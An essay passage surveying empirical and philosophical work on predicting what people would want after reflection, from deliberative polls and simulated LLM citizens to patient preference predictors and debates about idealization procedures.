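On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, who only answered the survey twice. So if we pick two participants at random, the one who supported a proposal more strongly before the discussion still did so afterwards about 62% of the time. For controls, the figure was about 65%. In 2023, the figures were about 66% for participants and 69% for controls.

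Participants changed places more than controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues take this consistent effect of discussion as a sign that people reconsidered their views, which is plausible. But the effect is small compared with the reshuffling in the control group, which is the more discouraging result for anyone trying to forecast one person's considered opinion. Much of the apparent change of mind after a deliberative poll would probably have happened without it, because many people had no settled answer to start with.

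In 2022, the share of "no opinion" responses fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. These responses don't enter into τ. The simple forecast that people will keep their present view also can't be applied to people with no opinion.

A forecaster also cannot assume that discussion brings people together. In 2022, disagreement grew among participants on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% among the controls. In 2023, it grew among participants on only 9% of questions.

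The third poll took place in 2021 with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. It had no control group, but it did have transcripts from 116 groups. A language model scored each of 6,232 statements from 0 (against the proposal) to 2 (in favour). If statements averaged 1.5 in one group and 1 in another, opinion in the first group typically moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples, but Goyal and colleagues found no such effect for new ideas.

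They don't claim that the talk caused the shift, since people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing might then have argued for their new view. The link was weaker, but still clear, among people who said nothing on the topic. If the link is even partly causal, a forecast of what someone would think after deliberating needs to account for who else would take part.

### Informed opinions without informing anyone

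Deliberative polls are expensive, so political scientists have looked for a cheaper way to find out what informed people would want. Larry Bartels and, later, Scott Althaus used ordinary surveys that record how much each respondent knows about politics. They compared well-informed and badly informed people who were otherwise similar, and used the difference to estimate what the badly informed would prefer if they knew more. Researchers often call this estimate an "enlightened preference".

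In a simple version, the probability P that someone supports a policy follows

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·x + k(c + d·x),

where x describes the person (age, income, education, religion and so on) and k measures their knowledge from 0 to 1. The term d allows knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently. A union member and a shop owner might move in opposite directions as they learn about a tax. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets k to 1 for everybody and calculates P again.

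In 1996, Bartels applied this approach to six American presidential elections. He estimated that full information would have changed an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did about five points better than they would have among fully informed voters.

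The estimate is valid only if people who know little would, if they learned more, think the same as well-informed people with the same recorded characteristics. Apart from knowledge, the two groups must not differ systematically in anything else that affects opinion.

Suppose 40% of the worst-informed renters in their thirties support a new tram line, and 60% of the best-informed do. The method gives an uninformed renter a 60% chance of supporting the line once informed. But people who ride trams may read more about transport, and may want the line because they would use it. The same facts might barely change a motorist's view. Adding car ownership to x would solve this problem, but researchers can adjust only for what the survey measured.

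Random assignment avoids the difficulty. If organizers briefed a random half of the uninformed renters and support rose from 40% to 45%, we would know the briefing caused the five points. The other fifteen might come from tram riding, or from knowledge that takes years to build up. So even when both methods work, a deliberative poll tests the effect of some reading and several hours of talk, while the statistical method tries to estimate what someone would want if they knew as much as people who have followed politics for most of their adult lives.

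### Fast answers and slow ones

Both methods work best for groups, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what a given individual would conclude after more thought. Part of their motivation was AI safety, since a system that imitates human decisions, as in Christiano's proposals, should imitate careful ones, and careful judgments are expensive to collect. They hoped a machine could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones.

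The project used two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after Fermi estimation, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web. Participants in the Fermi task gave a probability after 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The project collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgments from 594.

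Evans and colleagues scored each method by its mean squared error. If a person's slow answer was 0.8 and the method predicted 0.5, the error was 0.3² = 0.09. A method that always predicted 0.5 had an average error of 0.138 on Fermi questions and 0.137 on Politifact. The best method reduced these to 0.098 and 0.123. It pooled everyone's judgments on the same question and ignored who was answering, so it had learned very little about individuals. The comparison didn't include the forecast that people will keep their fast answer.

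A "clairvoyant" method, used for comparison, knew the truth and predicted that every person would state it with complete confidence. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than always predicting 0.5, because people given a few more minutes often remain unsure or wrong. Today's language models know much more about whales than the models of 2018, but this alone wouldn't let them predict what a particular person would conclude in four minutes. The same is true of preferences, since an AI that knew which flat would make someone happiest still might not know which one they would choose after a weekend's thought.

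Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for several reasons:

- Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. There was not much change to predict.
- Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. The median participant answered only five questions, and the best two-thirds may all have been equally skilled.
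- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms they tried to learn which questions people would find hard.

They suggested that future studies use tasks that have richer answers and benefit more from extra thought. They had also asked researchers to judge how useful various machine-learning papers were for their own work, which would have been much closer to a test of preferences, but too few volunteers took part.

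### Simulated citizens

Current language models can write a plausible speech for almost any kind of person. This has encouraged researchers to build simulated publics from "agents", copies of a model that each answer as a particular citizen. If the agents' answers changed in the same way as real people's views, researchers could use them to predict the result of a deliberative poll, or of a person's private reflection, without anyone having to go through it.

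Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. Jang and colleagues took 498 records from the first survey and used each of six language models to build one agent per record, based on the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again and then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

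The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who picked a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

One model came close to the panel's starting point, but none did to its end point. Reading the arguments raised support for the reactors slightly among the real citizens and lowered it in five of the six models. After the debates, every simulated panel had a majority for halting construction. A prediction that nobody would change sides would have been off by 2.2 percentage points on the final share, while the simulations were off by 10 to 29 points.

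Jang and colleagues ran further tests to find out why the agents' positions shifted. In one, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own contributions. The results differed from those of the debates by at most nine points, so a large part of the shift didn't depend on hearing other agents. In another, agents received the same argument against their current position with different labels. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. It would be odd for a person to abandon a position because they were told they had just argued against it, even though people may trust themselves more than strangers.

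All six models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name made little difference to the results, so the models apparently did not use that information in the simulation.

A forecast of how someone's views will change is also not much use if it gets their starting views wrong. In a separate part of the study, 640 simulated Koreans answered eight policy questions from national surveys. Their answers differed from the real public's by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Where two real groups differed in their support for a position, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

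These tests put the models at a disadvantage in some respects. The models had only five facts about each person, and a few summaries and three rounds of text are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. The organizers also never released the individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the simulation correctly predicted any particular citizen. Many people on the real panel could have switched in opposite directions while the total stayed at 59%. The study is strong evidence against using such agents to stand in for a public, but weaker evidence about a model that has read ten years of one person's letters.

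Simulations can also fail because the agents change their views too little. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), discussion seldom changed the agents' initial preferences substantially, and the agents mostly used it to justify positions they already held. Jang and colleagues found that about half of their agents changed sides on policy questions when nothing reminded them of their starting position, but adding a single line that restated it sharply reduced the switching. Because one line of a prompt can have this much effect, the agents' behavior is very weak evidence of how easily real people change their minds.

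### Forecasts of moral judgments and personal values

Machines do much better at predicting what people think now. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations that weren't in its training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time.

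This number measures how well Delphi predicted the crowdworkers' ordinary judgments, not the ones they would reach on reflection. Jiang and colleagues connect the project to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later added that general principles should be used to correct those judgments as well as be revised to fit them, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi doesn't complete this process. A perfect imitation of the crowdworkers' answers would include any prejudice they share, even one they would give up after an hour's argument.

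In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) prompted people to reflect, then predicted their judgments. In the main study, 21 participants watched a computer character collect apples in a small world divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. A chatbot then suggested which features each participant seemed to be basing their judgments on, offered alternatives and asked whether these mattered. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, the participants labelled 50 new scenarios, and a language model used the conversation to predict each person's labels.

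These predictions reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A similar system that collected people's examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an accident, and the system scored 65% with the reflective dialogue and 53% without it. With so few participants, the difference could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27 points.

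Of all the tests of individuals so far, this one comes closest to predicting reflective preferences, because the correct answers came from people who had just been thinking about their values. The dialogue may have helped because it led people to form clearer preferences, or only because it gave the model more information about preferences they already had. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went through the stage for revising their initial judgments, which fits the second explanation. In interviews, however, several people said the chatbot's suggestions had changed their idea of respect.

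If the chatbot suggests that picking up litter is respectful and a participant adopts the idea, the system has helped to produce the preference it then predicts. Its prediction may be accurate, but a chatbot that made other suggestions might have led the same person to a different definition of "respectful" and predicted that one just as well. An experiment could test whether suggestions have this effect by randomly splitting participants into two groups, giving each group different suggestions, and comparing their labels.

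More reflection also isn't always the best way to improve a forecast. In the self-driving car study, a small neural network was right 79% of the time after training on 30 labelled examples from each person, with no conversation about their reasons. The reflective system used only six examples. In the apple world, where people disagreed more about what respect meant, the network was right only 59% of the time with 30 examples.

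### Patients who cannot be asked

Hospitals already act on predictions of what a person would want under hypothetical conditions. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they were able to, and a normative claim that others should act on the answer.

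The idealization is modest compared with CEV. It restores the patient's ability to decide and describes the situation to them, but doesn't make them wiser or better. Even so, relatives often get the answer wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, reports that they are rarely more than 68% accurate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study in which surrogates correctly predicted whether a patient would want to take part in research only a little over half the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with 68% if the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment.

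In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, a large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and record their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness. A model could then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from those of similar people. For example, it could estimate how likely a 65-year-old woman with advanced cancer would be to want intensive care if she developed a chest infection.

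The first working version appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added details about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the predictor's developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that a more ambitious kind of predictor would work in the near future.

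Whether 70.6% accuracy is impressive depends on how evenly people were divided. If 65% wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time. Beating the partners is a fairer test, since partners are among the people hospitals would otherwise ask.

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal complained that it would treat patients as members of a demographic group. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized predictor, a language model trained on what the individual has written, said and chosen. As of April 2026, some of them were working on a detailed prototype, but they had not completed and formally tested one. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a related project in Singapore, which would use a series of scenarios to learn how someone's priorities, such as living longer or staying independent, change with the circumstances.

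Earp and colleagues cite a study as evidence that personalized predictors could work. They report that a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, approaching the consistency of people's own answers two weeks apart. The figure matches a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, where it was the ratio of the model's accuracy to people's consistency in repeating their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for instance, the model gets about 68% right. That is still a strong result, because people's inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. But the participants weren't asked to reflect between the two surveys, so the study, like Delphi, concerns present attitudes.

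The medical tests have a similar limitation. They compare a forecast with what healthy or at least competent people say about an imagined emergency, and a person may say something else when the emergency comes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Suppose a predictor is right about 70.6% of people's present choices between yes and no, and 30% of people will later reverse their choice for reasons unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. It will then be right about the later choice in

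0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3 ≈ 58%

of cases.

Even a short exercise can lead people to revise such choices. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one preference along the way. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered their settings for the pain and cost trade-offs from 5 to 1, and described resuscitation as a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". Lifestyle preferences stayed the same, while goals of care and the trade-offs varied more. The sample is tiny, but the pattern suggests that a predictor trained on people's first answers to a form would miss some of what they conclude after considering a few cases.

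Nobody can check a prediction for the patients who most need one, those who have lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues point out that such a patient can't answer now, and never will if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before. Earp and colleagues recommend comparing predictors with human surrogates on hypothetical cases. They also recommend studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could ask these patients what they want shortly before they lose that ability and again if they recover.

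Forecasts for children are even harder. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant that doctors thought she needed to survive. She understood the consequences and insisted that she would not change her mind. She later did, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. We therefore know that she came to endorse the decision to have the transplant, but not what she would have decided as an adult in the girl's place.

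The evidence in such cases is also skewed toward patients who had the treatment, because those who die after refusing it, as Hannah might have, can't say whether they regret it. Some choices also shape the preferences by which people later judge them. If patients tend to be glad of their choice whether they accept or refuse an operation, a predictor could correctly forecast that a child would endorse whichever decision was made.

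Wilkinson and colleagues suggest first testing forecasts of future values in lower-stakes situations, such as how people react to exam results or to getting a job. Researchers would record the model's predictions, wait, and then ask people how they reacted, which is slow but sound. Success would show that the model can predict how people respond to ordinary events, and give some reason to trust its predictions about similar but more serious ones.

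### From a few days to many years

Suppose a developer wants an AI to act on what Nina would want after thinking about a question for two days, using her usual sources and talking to the people she usually talks to. The developer could recruit people like her and have the AI forecast what each would conclude. A random half of them would then spend two days on the question, and the developer would compare their answers with the forecasts and with the other half's answers. This can all be done with current methods, and we would learn how far to trust two-day forecasts for similar people and questions.

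It would tell us much less about a longer period. Consider the woman who gives her family's interests a weight of 0.6 over those of strangers, and two theories of how reflection affects her. On the first, her weight approaches 0.5 ever more slowly:

w(t) = 0.5 + 0.1 × exp(−t/10),

where t is the number of days she has spent reflecting. On the second, it falls by 0.01 a day. After two days, the theories predict 0.582 and 0.580, a difference that no survey could detect. After fifty days, they predict about 0.50 and 0.10. She has either settled into a mild preference for her family or almost lost it.

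Data from a two-day study can't distinguish these theories, and more of it would help only slightly, but data from the fiftieth day would settle the matter. A model of how people weigh arguments can help us extrapolate if it has worked well in many other settings. But even a single month of full-time reflection is thousands of times longer than the four minutes that Evans and colleagues studied.

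QACI and HCH try to avoid long reflection by combining short periods. Forecasts for such periods can be tested, but errors can build up as the periods are combined. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance each day of correctly forecasting the notes a QACI user leaves for the next day, and never recovers from a mistake. It then has about a 21% chance of being right after thirty days. Real errors may be less harmful, since a sensible user might notice something wrong in the notes and correct it.

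On the later days, the user also faces material unlike anything in an ordinary day. An AI that can forecast how someone would answer a normal question might not be able to forecast how they would respond to twenty days of notes written by slightly different versions of themselves. Developers could test one step of the process by having the AI write the notes it expects for the nineteenth day, giving them to the real user, and comparing the user's response with the forecast. This test assumes that the AI predicted the earlier steps correctly.

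Someone who reflects for ten years in a monastery might come out with different values. But people aren't assigned to monasteries at random, so the monks' conclusions depend partly on what kind of person enters and stays. Bartels and Althaus faced the same difficulty with well-informed voters. Nobody has ever reflected under the conditions that CEV describes, so the forecast can't be compared with the conclusions of even an unrepresentative group.

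## Can evidence settle which idealization procedure is right?

Even a perfect forecaster would predict that the woman with the road bike keeps it under one idealization procedure and returns it under another, so designers would still have to choose which forecast to act on. There is a short argument that no further forecast or observation could make this choice for them:

1. Acceptable idealization procedures give different results for the same person.
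2. No further fact about the person or the world marks one of these procedures as right.
3. So choosing one requires a normative premise.

The normative premise would be a bridge assumption, which links observable facts to the claim that one procedure is right. An example is the assumption that what people want when they are rested counts for more than what they want at midnight.

Calling a procedure "acceptable" is already a judgment. Brainwashing and head injuries also change what people want, and nobody suggests using them to find out what someone would want on reflection. The argument depends only on more than one procedure remaining after we discard the hopeless ones. Evidence is still useful, since experiments could show, for example, that a procedure gives nearly random results or that two very different procedures almost always agree.

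### The hope that procedures agree

If all acceptable procedures led a person to the same wishes, designers could use any of them. But we have seen that hearing the same material in a different order can change the result. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly claims that different early experiences can lead someone to different but equally consistent preferences. If so, we couldn't tell which preferences are better by looking for contradictions. These examples don't show how often results diverge.

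Whether people would reach the same moral ideals after a certain kind of reflection is an empirical question, and people who disagree about the nature of morality can still agree on the answer. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and antirealists deny this. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* gives the example of an antirealist follower of Kant and a realist who both expect all humans to reach the same ideals. They disagree only about whether those ideals would be true independently of anyone's attitudes.

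*Convergence and Compromise*, published in 2025 by the research organization Forethought, reviews the case that different people would converge. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. Some disputes that look moral are really factual, as when two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Opinion on slavery, democracy and the status of women has moved in broadly the same direction over a few hundred years. Superintelligent advisers could also point out errors that people would then recognize.

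Forethought doesn't find this case convincing. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about it is weak evidence of what people want for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences would both start by curing diseases. With enough technology, the first might then create a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second might think nearly worthless. Agreement can also come from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pushed hard for an end to polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

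The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral debate has historically tended to produce agreement, so people who were rational and fully informed would probably resolve their current disagreements too. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that past agreement may have had causes other than reasoning. If it did, it is weak evidence about whether people who respond only to reasons would agree.

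All the procedures for a single person start from the same brain, which removes one source of divergence, but two versions of Fred could still diverge in the way that different people might. In Forethought's analogy, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may be like the first ten metres.

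The two Freds could still diverge without their factual errors, because reflection has what Forethought calls "free parameters". Fred has to decide how to resolve conflicts among his preferences, how much to trust his first intuitions over a simpler theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far he is willing to move from what he wants now. Even if both versions became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently.

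Forethought, however, asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible. A machine could help Nina choose her lunch with much less agreement. For decisions like the midnight bike order, researchers could randomly assign similar buyers to a night's sleep, a talk with a partner or an hour with their bank statements. If about the same share of each group kept the bike, the choice of procedure would probably matter less, although individuals might still have changed their minds in opposite directions.

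Convergence may also be a matter of degree, and *science informed normativity* describes a spectrum. At one end, small initial differences lead to very different values. At the other, even very different values become similar because they turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing. For example, an egoist might come to agree with a utilitarian after ceasing to believe in any deep difference between one person and another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) is much less optimistic about convergence, and rejects the idea of a hidden goal that AI must help humanity discover.

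Even if all idealization procedures agreed, their result might not deserve our trust. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers an idea that would take over every version of him approaching full information, whatever precautions they took. Every forecast of what he would want on reflection would then agree, but he might still be right to avoid the idea.

### Is full information neutral?

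One could argue that there is a fact about which procedure is right, because the right one is the one with the most information. On this view, adding information corrects ignorance without favouring anyone's values. *Position* gives a reason to treat accuracy as special, which is that accurate beliefs make almost any set of goals easier to achieve. It calls this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". Carlsmith adds that if there are no independent truths about value, a person with full information has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to wait for new information before deciding.

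This works well for mistakes like Fred's, but not for many other cases. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he may not be able to work out which even if he knows all the facts. Carlsmith supposes that he would decide there is a morally relevant difference, but that depends on how Giovanni resolves conflicts between his beliefs. If Hume was right that people can't learn what to want for its own sake from incomplete knowledge of the world, they can't learn it from complete knowledge either.

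Complete knowledge would also require a very different kind of mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien who shares his past.

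A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose it contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and an altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. A procedure that gives her all available information would presumably include the novel. Before she reads it, doing so seems to her like being brainwashed, but afterwards she would say it had enlightened her. She can predict exactly what she would think after finishing the book, but as Carlsmith observes, such forecasts don't settle whether she should read it.

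Some work in decision theory helps to show what a forecast leaves out. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under broad conditions, people should expect to gain by refining their values before they act. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then the arborist realizes that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he wants the rind. The proof assumes that

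U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)],

where U₀(A) is how much someone values option A now, U₁(A) is how much they will value it after more careful thought, and E is the average over the results they consider possible.

Suppose the arborist values sharing the orange at 5. She thinks there may be two ways to share it, one worth 8 to her and the other worth 2, and that without further thought she is equally likely to get either. The average is 5, so her valuation satisfies the equation. She gains from thinking because she can then ask for the division worth 8.

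The altruist's valuation does not satisfy it. Suppose she values a selfish life at 2 and knows she would value it at 9 after reading the novel. If she trusted the novel as a guide, she would raise her valuation to 9 on the forecast alone. Instead, she avoids the book. The theorem doesn't show that this is a mistake, because it applies only to people who already trust the process in this sense. London and Mohseni also set aside transformative experiences and consider only people who are working out more precisely what they are already committed to.

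Idealizing someone by giving them full information can even conflict with what they want. Carlsmith describes a person who cares little about the truth and would, if he could, close off inquiry and lock in comforting falsehoods. Giving his idealized self all the facts overrides that wish. Most of us would probably approve, but we would be relying on a view about the importance of truth that he doesn't share.

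### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised a more general challenge to subjectivists, who think that things are good for people because people want them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries before relying on it, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with flat batteries would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person before asking what they want if their wishes track an independent truth about what is good. Subjectivists deny that there is any such truth, so Enoch asks why they don't take people as they are.

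Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but doing so gives answers that hardly anyone accepts, such as that box A is best for Fred. Relying on idealized desires gives better answers, but Enoch thinks that isn't enough to justify the theory, because many different theories could give the same ones. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested that idealizing reflects how people ordinarily justify claims about value, for example by imagining an option more fully. According to Enoch, people do this because they implicitly believe in independent values. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value.

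Sobel replies that idealizing does track an independent fact, namely what an option would really be like, though this isn't a fact about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. These precautions give the person a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and the testers don't need any opinion about which flavour should win. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't, in a sense, really for that thing. He also doubts that philosophers chose idealization to get the answers they wanted, since it is so hard to know what a highly idealized person would want.

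Others avoid the problem by idealizing less. Donald Hubin counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information only to find out how they can get it. Enoch objects that Hubin also has to explain why only some desires count. Another reply compares reflection to seeing colour. Even if a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, we would still judge its colour in daylight and not under a yellow street lamp. So we can prefer some conditions to others without believing that colours exist independently of observers. But almost everyone accepts daylight as the standard for colour, and people have no comparable standard for reflection. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's reply and again questioned why only some of people's responses should count.

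Sobel's reply seems right, but it fixes only some of the settings in the road bike case. The woman needs an accurate idea of what it would be like to own this bike, which includes the excitement of riding it but not the excitement of having just watched a race. It also includes how often she would ride, so the neglected rowing machine is relevant. But once she understands both the rides and the effect on her bank balance, Sobel's reply doesn't settle how she should weigh one against the other. It also relies on the normative premise that desires deserve more authority when they respond to what their objects are really like. Most people would accept this premise, but a taste test couldn't establish it.

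### Letting the person decide

Perhaps the person's own meta-preferences determine which procedure is right. If the woman with the bike thinks she makes her best decisions after talking to her partner, a designer could use that procedure because it is the one she trusts.

Testing an idealization procedure would be easy if people were built like Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a dedicated slot. We could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the contents of the slot stayed the same. But we could also read Clippy's goal directly, so we wouldn't need idealization to find it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot and that their beliefs, desires and ways of thinking are tangled together. Idealization is supposed to produce their values in the first place, so we can't test a procedure by asking whether it preserves them.

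A person's own views about how to reflect can also conflict. Carlsmith imagines that Bob would organize his inner debate differently depending on the weather, his breakfast, or the order in which he read certain books. If we asked Bob which of these debates represents him best, his answer might depend on the same things. Telling him to use the best procedure would be like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote using the best one.

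Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, describes this as a regress. Meta-preferences are values, so they can conflict like any others, and resolving those conflicts requires further preferences. This either goes on forever or ends in an arbitrary choice. That argument seems too pessimistic about people whose meta-preferences, unlike Bob's, don't conflict. If the woman has a firm rule against keeping anything she orders after midnight, and none of her other preferences conflict with it, a designer can follow the rule.

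We need a reason to let even a clear meta-preference override another desire. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. It seems obvious that an idealized Harriet would lose the cruel desire, just as Fred would lose his hatred of Steve. But both of Harriet's attitudes are desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should take priority. A kind man whose father taught him to despise softness might wish he felt less sympathy for other people, yet far fewer of us would want idealization to remove his sympathy. Our judgment about Harriet may therefore rest partly on our own disapproval of cruelty, not only on her meta-preference.

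Relying on people's present meta-preferences also puts those preferences beyond criticism. Some people would happily look at a pattern of pixels that would take control of their minds. Others would fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that challenged them. We want to tell these people that they wouldn't choose such a procedure if they thought about it more carefully.

### Letting the improved person decide

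The obvious next step is to use the procedure that the person would choose on reflection, but then we have to say which kind of reflection. The circle closes if a procedure approves itself. Let F(s) be the person that procedure F would produce from the actual person s. Then F passes the test if

F(s) endorses F.

This test is too easy to pass. The altruist ends up glad to have read the egoist novel if the procedure includes it, and glad to have avoided it if the procedure leaves it out, so both procedures pass. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

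More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith considers defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. Each step of their reasoning must be one that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checks. Any limit seems arbitrary, because a longer process might catch a mistake.

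Carlsmith notes that this is a problem for a procedure whose output is supposed to *constitute* the truth about his values. Someone who only wants a process they would trust more than their present judgment does not have this problem, and a designer might well settle for such a process.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Paul Christiano suggests doing so in "baby steps", each of which approves the next. If s₀ is the actual person, then

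s₁ = F₁(s₀), s₂ = F₂(s₁), and so on,

where s₀ endorses F₁, s₁ endorses F₂, and each later version endorses the step that follows. This test is harder to pass than self-approval because it starts with the actual person, so the altruist can refuse the novel. Christiano thinks that a few such steps could deal with the most urgent problems, such as having no time to think because of an impending catastrophe. After that, the hard questions about which idealizations are best would return. He considers even the simplest steps value-laden, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

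Small steps can also add up to a change that the person would have refused. Suppose the altruist gives other people's interests a weight of 100, and each version of her accepts any step that lowers it by up to 5. After twenty steps the weight could be zero. We could also require the original altruist to approve the final result, but she might reject good conclusions because she couldn't yet understand the reasons for them.

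### A truth to track

If moral realism is true, there is an independent truth of the kind Enoch's watch example requires. The right procedure would be the one most likely to find that truth, so there would be a fact about which procedure is right. Spizzirri says that alignment would then be a problem of estimation rather than specification. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that, on this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

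Spizzirri points out that realists disagree radically about what the moral truths are, and that we don't know how to tell whether a system has found them or has only learned the biases in its data. To check a procedure for finding moral truths, we would need to know some of those truths already.

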